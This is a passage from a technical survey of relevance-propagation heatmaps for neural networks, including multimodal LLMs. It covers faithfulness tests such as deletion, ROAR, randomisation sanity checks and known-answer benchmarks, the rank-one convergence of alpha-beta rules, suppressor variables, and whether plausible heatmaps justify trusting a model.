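The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the set $P$ of image or sound tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in relevance count. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. LIME discards its changes after each token, so the model's weights stay the same.

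With LIME, the image's share of relevance in LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the sound's share in Qwen2-Audio rose from 0.34 to 0.42. These increases are unsurprising because LIME optimises relevance in this direction. More interestingly, relevance also moved to the right places, although LIME is not given their locations. The fraction of image relevance on the object in question rose from 27% to 35%, and the fraction of sound relevance on the right stretch of audio rose from 31% to 57%.

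The models also hallucinated less:

| Test | Without LIME | With LIME |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5: is an object in the picture? (accuracy) | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5: CHAIR score for invented objects in captions (lower is better) | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: same caption test | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio: is a sound in the recording? (accuracy, random sounds) | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio: same test with misleading sounds | 50.1% | 53.1% |

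LLaVA's captions may have improved partly because they mentioned less, as the proportion of real objects they named fell from 75.2% to 72%. Qwen2.5-VL did not show this trade-off. Qwen2-Audio still performed close to chance on misleading sounds.

The best evidence that relevance matters comes from controls on questions about objects that were present in the image. LLaVA-1.5 answered 83.2% of these questions correctly when unmodified and 90.4% with LIME. Its accuracy was 83.4% when relevance was moved to randomly chosen tokens, 82.7% when it was moved away from the image, and 79.8% when it was moved away from the object itself. The benefit therefore depends on which tokens gain relevance. A general bias towards answering "yes" would also help on these questions, but it could not easily explain the gains on the full test, which includes questions about absent objects.

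These results support using relevance as a control signal, but they do not show that 0.10 accurately measured the image's contribution. Allouche and Keshet argue that because LRP conserves relevance, LIME can only redistribute it, but AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax, as described earlier. LIME also made LLaVA-1.5 generate text about nine times more slowly when run with seven steps. MemVR, a competing method that does not use LRP, reached 88.5% on the easiest version of the object test with almost no slowdown, compared with 90.3% for LIME.

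In longer answers, each new word also depends on the words before it. If a model has already written "plate", that word may receive much of the relevance for "fork", even though the model wrote "plate" because of the picture. A share calculated for one word at a time can therefore understate the picture's influence. Earlier words can also distort the heatmap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that the activation map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, and they developed a method that estimates this interference and subtracts it.

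*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) explains a whole answer at once. It multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and combines the results across layers, which takes one backward pass for each generated word. It then averages the words' maps, giving more weight to words the model predicted with more confidence. It also favours words closely linked to the question when making the picture's map, and words closely linked to the picture when making the question's map. Because the two maps weight the answer's words differently, comparing their totals does not show how much each modality contributed.

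On a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions, compared with 0.17 for the next best method. Shen also removed image patches, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much of the model's confidence in its answer remained. Averaged over the removal of the first 30% of patches, 62% remained with GLIMPSE, 72% with the next best method and 59% with the human maps, so the human maps were slightly better than GLIMPSE's at identifying the patches the model needed.

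Shen dismisses LRP as complex to implement with limited gains, but did not include it in either comparison. It is therefore still unclear whether GLIMPSE explains such models better than a current version of LRP. Shen also describes AttnLRP as sending relevance only through the values in attention, but that is how CP-LRP works.

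## Whether a heatmap follows the model

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Conservation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a rule gave the whole score to the top left pixel of every picture and zero to the rest. The relevances would add up to the score, but the heatmap would show nothing about how the network reached it.

Different methods also produce different heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the methods measure different quantities. But researchers can't directly determine the correct heatmap for a large network, so they have to test heatmaps indirectly, by changing the input, changing the network, or setting a task for which they know where the evidence is.

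### Deletion and insertion

The patch tests on VGG-16 and the word deletions on LSTMs described earlier are deletion tests. In these tests, a fast drop in the score means the heatmap ranked the parts of the input well. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts from most to least relevant, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, ran a deletion test on 1,000 photographs. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average relevance, one by one, with the same regions from a blurred copy. Several variants of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that sets negative values to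 zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

The usual objection is that a network may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. Erasing a peak from the bearing network's signal image leaves a gap in the trace, which no training image had. The prediction may then change because of the gap, not because the peak is missing. The extracted features have the same problem. Setting the standard deviation to its average while the energy stays high gives a combination that real vibrations hardly ever produce.

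One remedy is to use a more natural replacement. A blurred patch keeps the colours of the original and loses only its texture. For the bearing network, one could splice in a stretch of trace from a healthy recording, or recompute all seven features from a different stretch of signal. But the choice of replacement can determine the result. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared certain heatmaps with random ones. On an early version of their detector, one family of heatmaps did better than random when they replaced regions with a blur, but worse than random when they used an average colour.

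The other remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), is to remove the highest-ranked inputs from all the training examples and train a new network from scratch. Because the new network is trained on examples with these gaps, the gaps no longer fall outside its training data. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that this takes a lot of computation, and that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking in the original ROAR experiments.

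Retraining can also make a correct heatmap fail the test. Suppose a network relies entirely on the standard deviation, and the energy carries the same information. A correct heatmap would put all the relevance on the standard deviation. But a new network trained without the standard deviation would learn to use the energy and be just as accurate, so the heatmap would fail. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted inputs contain information available nowhere else in the data. Natural replacements, preferably of more than one kind, are better for testing whether a heatmap is faithful to one trained network.

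### Randomising the network

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second trains another network on the same pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network's heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, because it has learned no real connection between pictures and labels.

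Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. In the first test, its heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers randomised the top layers of an image classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps dropped to about zero. But when they ignored the signs of the heatmap values, the correlation remained high, and the bird in the picture was still visible after they randomised many layers.

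The main comparison did not include LRP, but its mixed result for gradient times input also applies to LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases, where the two methods are equivalent. The outline of the input remained most clearly visible in pictures with a background of zeros, such as handwritten digits. A plotted vibration trace can also have a background of zeros, so a heatmap of absolute relevances might look convincing even for an untrained bearing network.

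### Why some LRP rules barely depend on the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with the alpha-beta rule. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, heatmaps for VGG-16 hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers or explained a different class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

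The reason is mathematical. For a given input, each backward step of LRP multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose entries are the proportions in which each neuron's relevance is divided. If $Z_l$ is the matrix for layer $l$ and $R^{(n)}$ is the list of relevances at the top, the relevances at the input are

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R^{(n)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, none of the entries is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevances $v$, the result is then

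$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers can only rescale a fixed pattern $c$. This rescaling disappears when the software divides the heatmap by its largest value.

Two neurons per layer are enough to see this happen. Suppose that in every layer, the first neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 30% and 70%. The left half of the table shows what happens to a relevance of 1 that starts at either neuron:

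| Layers passed | Non-negative, from first neuron | Non-negative, from second neuron | Signed, from first neuron | Signed, from second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |
| Many | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.57 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

With non-negative proportions, the two starting points soon give the same result. In the right half, each neuron passes 2 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −1 times its relevance to the other one. The two results move apart, but the numbers grow quickly, which is why such heatmaps tend to be noisy. Every row still sums to 1, so checking conservation can't reveal either problem.

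To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent two random sets of relevances backwards from the same layer and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means that the two heatmaps have the same pattern. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image classifier, all the modified backward rules they tested reached at least 0.99, except for LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The alpha-beta rule converged with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and less strongly on VGG-16 with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$. Even in a small network with six layers, the median similarity for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was above 0.999999.

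Many practitioners use LRP-0 in the top layers and alpha-beta below them, but this only partly helps. In VGG-16, the upper layers could then determine how strongly each area of the picture was highlighted, but not which details stood out within that area. In ResNet-50, the problem remained. The proof does not apply directly to the gamma rule, which can produce negative proportions, but the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ as $\gamma$ grows.

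Later work supports the finding. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) derives similar results from milder assumptions that do not require non-negative matrices. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a newer variant, SplitLRP, on VGG-16. Randomising the last three layers left the pixel ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation of about 1.00).

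In a multimodal network, the effect depends on which layers use the rule. If only the image branch uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the fusion layers can still determine how much relevance the image gets in total, but they have little influence on where in the image it goes. If several layers above the fusion also use the rule, even the split between the modalities may hardly depend on the output being explained.

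### The case against the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, argue that randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods. They noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on these tests but well on deletion tests, and looked for flaws in the randomisation tests.

Their first objection concerns how the tests measure change. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$ with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, one of its factors is

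$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the heatmaps count as completely different. A program that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

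The second objection is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If these do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a group of weak activations outweighs a group of strong ones when both feed a neuron with random weights. For two groups of equal size whose activations differ by a factor of ten, the probability is about 3%.

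Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, because the residual connection carried most of the signal past the random layer. The LRP heatmap correctly barely changed. When they split the heatmap by path, only the part that had passed through the random layer changed a great deal.

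They conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Their argument about ranking is convincing, but it does not answer Sixt and colleagues' main finding, because two of Sixt and colleagues' experiments did not randomise any weights. One compared heatmaps for two classes, and the other sent random relevances backwards. In both, the network was fully trained and its activations were identical each time, so preserved activations do not justify getting the same heatmap for a cat and a dog.

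The two sides' results can both be true. Most of the photographs in these deletion tests show one main object. A heatmap that highlights this object regardless of which class is being explained will do well, because removing the object lowers the model's score. Pictures with several objects are a harder test, and so are multimodal tasks in which the relevant object depends on the question.

### Later versions of the test

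The outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed clearly from those of a random network. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did.

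*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. The first averages the heatmaps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This removes the advantage of noisy heatmaps. Gradient methods did worse than before, while LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ hardly changed. But the gap between the best and worst methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains a small part of it.

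The second repair does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and calculates

$$q = \frac{H(\hat{e}) - H(e)}{H(e)}$$

where $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the heatmaps before and after, and $H$ is the entropy of a histogram of their values. A random network should produce a more disorderly heatmap, so $q$ should be positive. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods, including LRP with the epsilon rule and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. All of them changed to some extent, so all passed the yes-or-no version of the test, but none came close to the theoretical maximum and none was consistently the best. In some settings, the epsilon rule ranked slightly below random heatmaps.

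That last result is hard to interpret because the histogram shows only how often each value occurs. If randomisation moved all the relevance from one object to another of the same size, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were. For one group of methods that included LRP, the second repair scored 0.74 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.60 for the original test, but on VGG-16 both scored about 0.65.

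Recent papers still differ in how they measure change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the randomisation test without SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports conflicting results for one heatmap. After randomisation, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the most relevant tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

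This can easily happen when all relevances are positive and similar in size. The maps (1.1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the most relevant input is the first in one map and the last in the other. A randomisation test should therefore include at least one measure that compares only the top of the ranking.

### Tasks with known answers

In a known-answer test, researchers know which part of the input holds the evidence and check whether the relevance lies there. They don't know how the network solved the task, so they usually restrict the test to correct predictions and to tasks that are hard to solve without that evidence.

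*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) applies this to questions about computer-generated pictures. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, each with a mask that marks the pixels of the relevant objects. The network is a relation network, the kind that Samek and colleagues explained with LRP. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the *K* top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask.

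Rank accuracy and mass accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a mask covers 100 pixels with a relevance of 1 each, and 10,000 background pixels have 0.02 each. The 100 most relevant pixels are all inside the mask, so rank accuracy is 100%, but mass accuracy is only 33% because the background holds 200 of the total relevance of 300.

The benchmark compares ten methods, including LRP, and its results sometimes contradict earlier comparisons on photographs. Arras and colleagues cite the results as evidence that other rules suit convolutional layers better than the epsilon rule. The network takes both a picture and a question, but the masks cover only the picture. The benchmark therefore tests where relevance lies within the picture, but not whether the right words received relevance or whether relevance was divided correctly between picture and question.

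In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used recordings in which they knew when the relevant events occurred. One network detected the word "little" in speech, another detected speech, music or dogs, and a third counted the kicks in artificial drum sequences. They also added coughs to all the "happy" examples in a set of emotional speech to see whether an explanation would reveal that a network was using the coughs as a shortcut.

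The researchers did not test LRP. Each of their methods silenced random stretches of a recording, or replaced them with noise, about 3,000 times, then fitted a simpler model to the changes in the output. They scored each explanation by how well it separated the event from the rest of the recording, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the word "little", every method scored almost 1. The drum scores were lower, partly because the annotations included the nearly silent end of each kick. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method scored very close to 1, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

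The methods ranked quite differently in deletion tests. For the drums, SHAP came first in these tests but last when judged against the known answers. Bolaños and colleagues therefore consider deletion scores a poor substitute for annotations. They cite evidence that a method can score better by assigning relevance to suppressor variables, which are inputs that carry no information about the answer but help a network cancel noise in another input.

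Whether relevance on an uninformative input is a flaw depends on the heatmap's purpose. Suppose a network detects damage from one sensor's signal after subtracting the hum recorded by a second sensor. The second sensor contains no information about the damage, so a known-answer test would count any relevance on it as an error. But the network uses that sensor, so a faithful heatmap should show it. The same conflict can arise in other multimodal networks where one sensor serves mainly to correct another.

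### Trivial controls

A high score on any of these tests means little unless we know what a heatmap unrelated to the network would score. Arras and colleagues include such a baseline, random relevances, in their test with singular and plural verbs. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, random relevances put the subject among the top two tokens in 24% of cases, far less often than AttnLRP or CP-LRP did. In GPT-2 small, gradient times input did so in 26% of cases, slightly less than the 28% for random relevances.

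The random baseline also showed that one of the measures was flawed. This measure counted a token as correct if it belonged to the subject and had positive relevance, or if it was outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. On the same Llama model, random values scored about 50% and AttnLRP only 38%. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's underlying assumption is wrong, because other words can legitimately support the prediction too.

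Kuturin and colleagues used stronger controls. Their network detects AI-generated photographs in product reviews, and they wanted to know whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for its verdict. They compared each heatmap with random values, a blob in the centre of the picture and the output of an edge detector. One test removed the highlighted regions by blurring them and measured the change in the score. Another compared the heatmap with the area that an editing tool had been asked to change. These are some of the results for 200 locally edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones:

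| Heatmap | Deletion, edited photos | Deletion, generated photos | Overlap with edit | Peak inside edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Centre | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edges | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 | 17.0% |
| Their own combined method | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 | 44.0% |

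(The deletion columns show the advantage over random values.)

The blob in the centre overlapped with the edits almost as well as the best method, and the edge detector's peak was inside the edit more often than the peak of any method that worked on all the photographs. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the success of these controls to the dataset. A large edit, for example, almost always covers the centre of the picture, and on the eight photographs with the largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 for overlap, against 0.743 for the combined method. Good localisation is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap follows the network.

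The deletion test separated the methods from the controls better. Of the 17 heatmaps compared, 12 did reliably better than random values on edited photographs, and eight did on generated ones. Neither the blob nor the edge detector was among them. The study did not include LRP, so its results don't show how LRP would have done.

The result also depended on the network. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on that version no heatmap did better than random values. If the score barely changes with the edit, any method has little to explain. The same could happen with a bearing network that predicts a long life for almost every recording.

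Control heatmaps for the bearing network would be easy to make by colouring every pixel of the trace equally, or by colouring each column of the image according to the number of pixels drawn in it. For the features, the control could be the size of each standardised value. If LRP did no better than these controls on a deletion test, the relevance it assigns to the peaks would not be evidence that the network had learned to use them.

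### Testing one branch at a time

All these tests need changes when a network has several branches. Deleting pixels while the extracted features stay intact can make a correct image heatmap look bad, because the features may carry the same information. In the earlier example of a sum capped at 1, removing one branch left the score unchanged, but removing the image when the features are already zero would lower it from 1 to 0. One should therefore run the deletion test on the image twice, once with the original features and once with features from another recording.

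Deleting a whole branch is only a rough test of the modality shares. In the small network used earlier to compare rules, the three lossless rules in the table gave the image different shares, but all ranked it above the features. The deletion test therefore gives the same result for all three rules and can't distinguish between their shares. Removing the image lowers the score from 5 to 2, and then removing the features lowers it to 0. A better check would measure, over many predictions, whether replacing a branch changes the score more when that branch had a larger total relevance.

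Ellis and colleagues did part of this with their sleep recordings when they compared LRP's relevance shares with the effects of replacing whole signals. Allouche and Keshet moved relevance to randomly chosen tokens as a control. Neither group randomised a single branch.

Randomising only one branch would show whether its heatmap depends on its own weights. The other branch's heatmap may also change, which isn't necessarily a fault, because that branch's contribution to the score can change even when its weights don't. Suppose random weights raise the output of the feature branch in the small network from 1 to 3. The neuron $h_1$ then switches off, the score becomes 7, and LRP-0 reduces the image's relevance from 5 to 1, although the image branch is unchanged.

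One can also randomise only the layers above the fusion. If the split between the modalities stays the same although the predictions change, the rules above the fusion probably show the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe. If the split changes but the pattern within the image does not, the rules in the image branch are the more likely cause. In the bearing network, though, a residual connection carries the branches' outputs past the LSTM, so randomising the LSTM alone would leave part of the computation intact. Some similarity between the old and new heatmaps would then be correct.

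## Whether a plausible heatmap is a reason to trust a model

A heatmap that passes these tests matches what the network computes. People who show heatmaps to engineers or doctors usually also want to establish that the network's predictions deserve trust. Their evidence is often plausibility, which is how well the heatmap matches what an expert expects. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who trusts an AI's cancer diagnosis because it is based on the same tissue the radiologist considers cancerous. Razzaq and Zhao similarly call their bearing network trustworthy because its heatmaps highlight peaks and the standard deviation.

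Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The heatmap follows the model.
2. The reader correctly names what the heatmap highlights.
3. What it highlights is truly connected with the outcome.
4. The model relies on it for other inputs too.

Therefore, one can trust the model's predictions.

A heatmap's plausibility can't establish that it reflects what influenced the model's prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations for AI that analyses tissue slides, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness to the model. A pathologist can judge whether a highlighted growth pattern is a known sign of aggressive prostate cancer, but finding out whether that region influenced the prediction requires changing it and rerunning the network. A heatmap that highlights the edge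 of the slide would look wrong to any pathologist, but it may be faithful, in which case it is a useful warning that the model relied on the edge.

### A region is not a concept

A heatmap highlights parts of the input, but the reader has to infer which property of those parts affected the model's output. If it highlights a peak in a vibration trace, for example, the relevant property may be the peak's height, width or timing.

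Suppose a trace has peaks of height 1 at samples 10 and 20 and is zero elsewhere. Network A outputs half the sum of all samples. Network B adds up $\text{ReLU}(x_t + x_{t+10} - 1)$ over all times $t$, so it responds to peaks that are ten samples apart. With the bias left out of the rule, LRP gives the same heatmap for both:

| Network | Output | Relevance of each peak | Output if the second peak moves to sample 25 |
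|---|---|---|---|
| A (strength) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B (spacing) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An engineer who concludes that the network uses the peaks is right about both networks. But if the machine runs at a different speed and the spacing between the peaks changes, only network B fails.

Concept-level relevance is a partial remedy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists one version, concept relevance propagation, among the methods for explaining single decisions. This method pauses the backward pass at a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one neuron or group of neurons, sets the rest to zero, and continues down to the input. Each neuron then has its own heatmap, and these heatmaps add up to the ordinary one.

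For example, in the small network used earlier to compare rules, the features' total relevance under LRP-0 is 0, which would split into −2 through $h_1$ and 2 through $h_2$.

Someone still has to name what each neuron detects, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why this can go wrong with a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor". If all the doctors in the examples are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them may detect either the profession or the gender. The model may therefore be inferring gender from profession, or only registering a gender that the text already gives. Finding out which requires sentences about men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men. Similarly, if high peaks are always wide in the training data,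 no number of ordinary recordings can show whether a neuron detects height or width.

Other methods start from concepts that experts have defined. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these concepts, then computes its answer from them alone. Lee and colleagues cite one for X-rays of knee osteoarthritis whose predictions improved significantly after experts corrected the concepts it had predicted. This is good evidence that concepts can help people correct predictions, but the model had to be built for this purpose, whereas LRP can be run on a finished network. Expert labels are also expensive, and experts disagree about them. Innani and colleagues add that a model's learned concept of "stroma" (connective tissue) may drift away from the clinical definition.

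### Relevance on an input unrelated to the target

An input that a heatmap correctly identifies as one the model uses may still be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose sensor one records a signal plus noise, and sensor two records only the same noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3. The correct model subtracts the second reading from the first and outputs 1. The relevances are 4 and −3, although sensor two is unrelated to the signal and is only a suppressor variable, like the sensor that recorded only hum in an earlier example.

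| Signal | Noise | Sensor one | Sensor two | Output | Relevance of sensor one | Relevance of sensor two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The last row is the most misleading. All the positive relevance is on the sensor that contains no signal, while the informative sensor looks like evidence against the correct answer.

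Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out this kind of example algebraically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and find that most of the explanation methods they study assign importance to the suppressor. The deletion test does too, because removing sensor two would change the output in the first row from 1 to 4. The model does depend on that sensor, so no test of faithfulness can solve this problem.

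In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested LRP on 100 generated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The class signal appeared only in the upper and lower left corners. A noise pattern covered both upper corners, so the upper right contained noise but no class signal. Even when the classifier was almost perfect, both LRP variants they tried gave the upper right corner considerable relevance, about as much as the upper left. The classifiers and data were linear, and Wilming and colleagues say that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

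Haufe and colleagues build a general criticism on these results. They ask for a "statistical association property", which means that a method gives a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. LRP lacks this property. (They say that LRP reduces to the weights in a linear model, whereas the definition used here multiplies each weight by its input. The criticism holds either way.)

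Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees relevance on age may wrongly conclude that age affects the disease or, knowing that it doesn't, may reject a good model. The plausibility of a heatmap is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model is good.

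One remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. If signal and noise are independent, the covariance is zero for sensor two and equals the variance of the signal for sensor one. But these covariances describe the whole dataset, so they are the same for every recording. PatternAttribution, which applies this idea to single predictions of neural networks, clearly beat LRP in the test with small images. However, its heatmap for an individual image closely matched the average heatmap and hardly resembled the image.

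*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one prediction and then converts its weights in a similar way. On a benchmark with nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal gave less importance to irrelevant inputs than other methods did. It needs the training data as well as the network, which is a reasonable requirement if the question is about the data.

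### Watermarks that mattered and watermarks that did not

Relevance can also fail to separate informative inputs from merely conspicuous ones. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did.

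The networks trained on the informative watermark relied on it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. The networks trained on balanced watermarks stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Watermarked areas received about twice the average importance in all three groups, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance for LRP with the epsilon rule, and 54% with the alpha-beta rule. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 3% for either rule. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values, the epsilon rule gave watermarked areas less importance than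 the same areas without a watermark, but the alpha-beta rule still gave them more.

They conclude that the heatmaps depend mainly on conspicuous image structure, not on what the network learned. The experiment probably overstates this somewhat, because they took absolute values before comparing areas. A watermark that counts strongly in favour of "dog" could then get the same score as one whose positive and negative contributions cancel. Signed totals might separate the networks better. But many published heatmaps also drop the signs, so the result is still a serious problem for anyone who reads a bright area as proof that the network has learned to use it.

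### Explaining the model or the world

The usual reply to the suppressor argument is that LRP explains the model, not the world. The correct model subtracts 3, so a heatmap without that −3 would misdescribe it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues develop this reply for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Shapley values come in two versions. The interventional version changes inputs independently of one another. The observational version accounts for what the known inputs imply about the missing ones, so an input can receive credit merely because it correlates with one the model uses. For example, body mass index received observational credit in a mortality model that did not use it.

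Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, which is what an applicant facing that model would want. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking was better at identifying the 40 because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

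Researchers still disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends the interventional version for almost all uses, and another that prefers the observational version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The observational version would not remove sensor two from the earlier example either, because sensor two's reading carries information about the signal once sensor one's reading is known, even though it carries none by itself.

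The reply works as a defence of LRP. Wilming and colleagues themselves accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging. An engineer who sees the −3 learns that unplugging sensor two would raise the prediction from 1 to 4. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the premise that the highlighted input is connected with the outcome. Support for that premise has to come from outside the heatmap. Such support exists for the XJTU-SY bearings, because the size of the vibration defines when a bearing's life is over.

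### From one prediction to the rest

A single faithful heatmap can refute a general claim. For example, relevance on the image disproves the claim that a network never uses the image. The same heatmap can't establish that the network always uses the image, since other inputs may activate different neurons. Razzaq and Zhao found this kind of change in their earlier model, CARLE, where the influence of the standard deviation grew as the damage progressed.

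Looking at more heatmaps helps, but a handful can easily miss a problem. Suppose a network relies on something irrelevant in 5% of its predictions. Ten randomly chosen heatmaps would have a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of including none of those predictions. A reader would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might still not recognise it. These figures also assume a random sample, which published examples rarely are.

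Software can sort thousands of heatmaps into groups, so that people need to inspect only a few from each. Delzer and Bender found that one such method, spectral relevance analysis, struggled when the relevant features were complex or when some groups were very small, so rare cases are still easy to miss.

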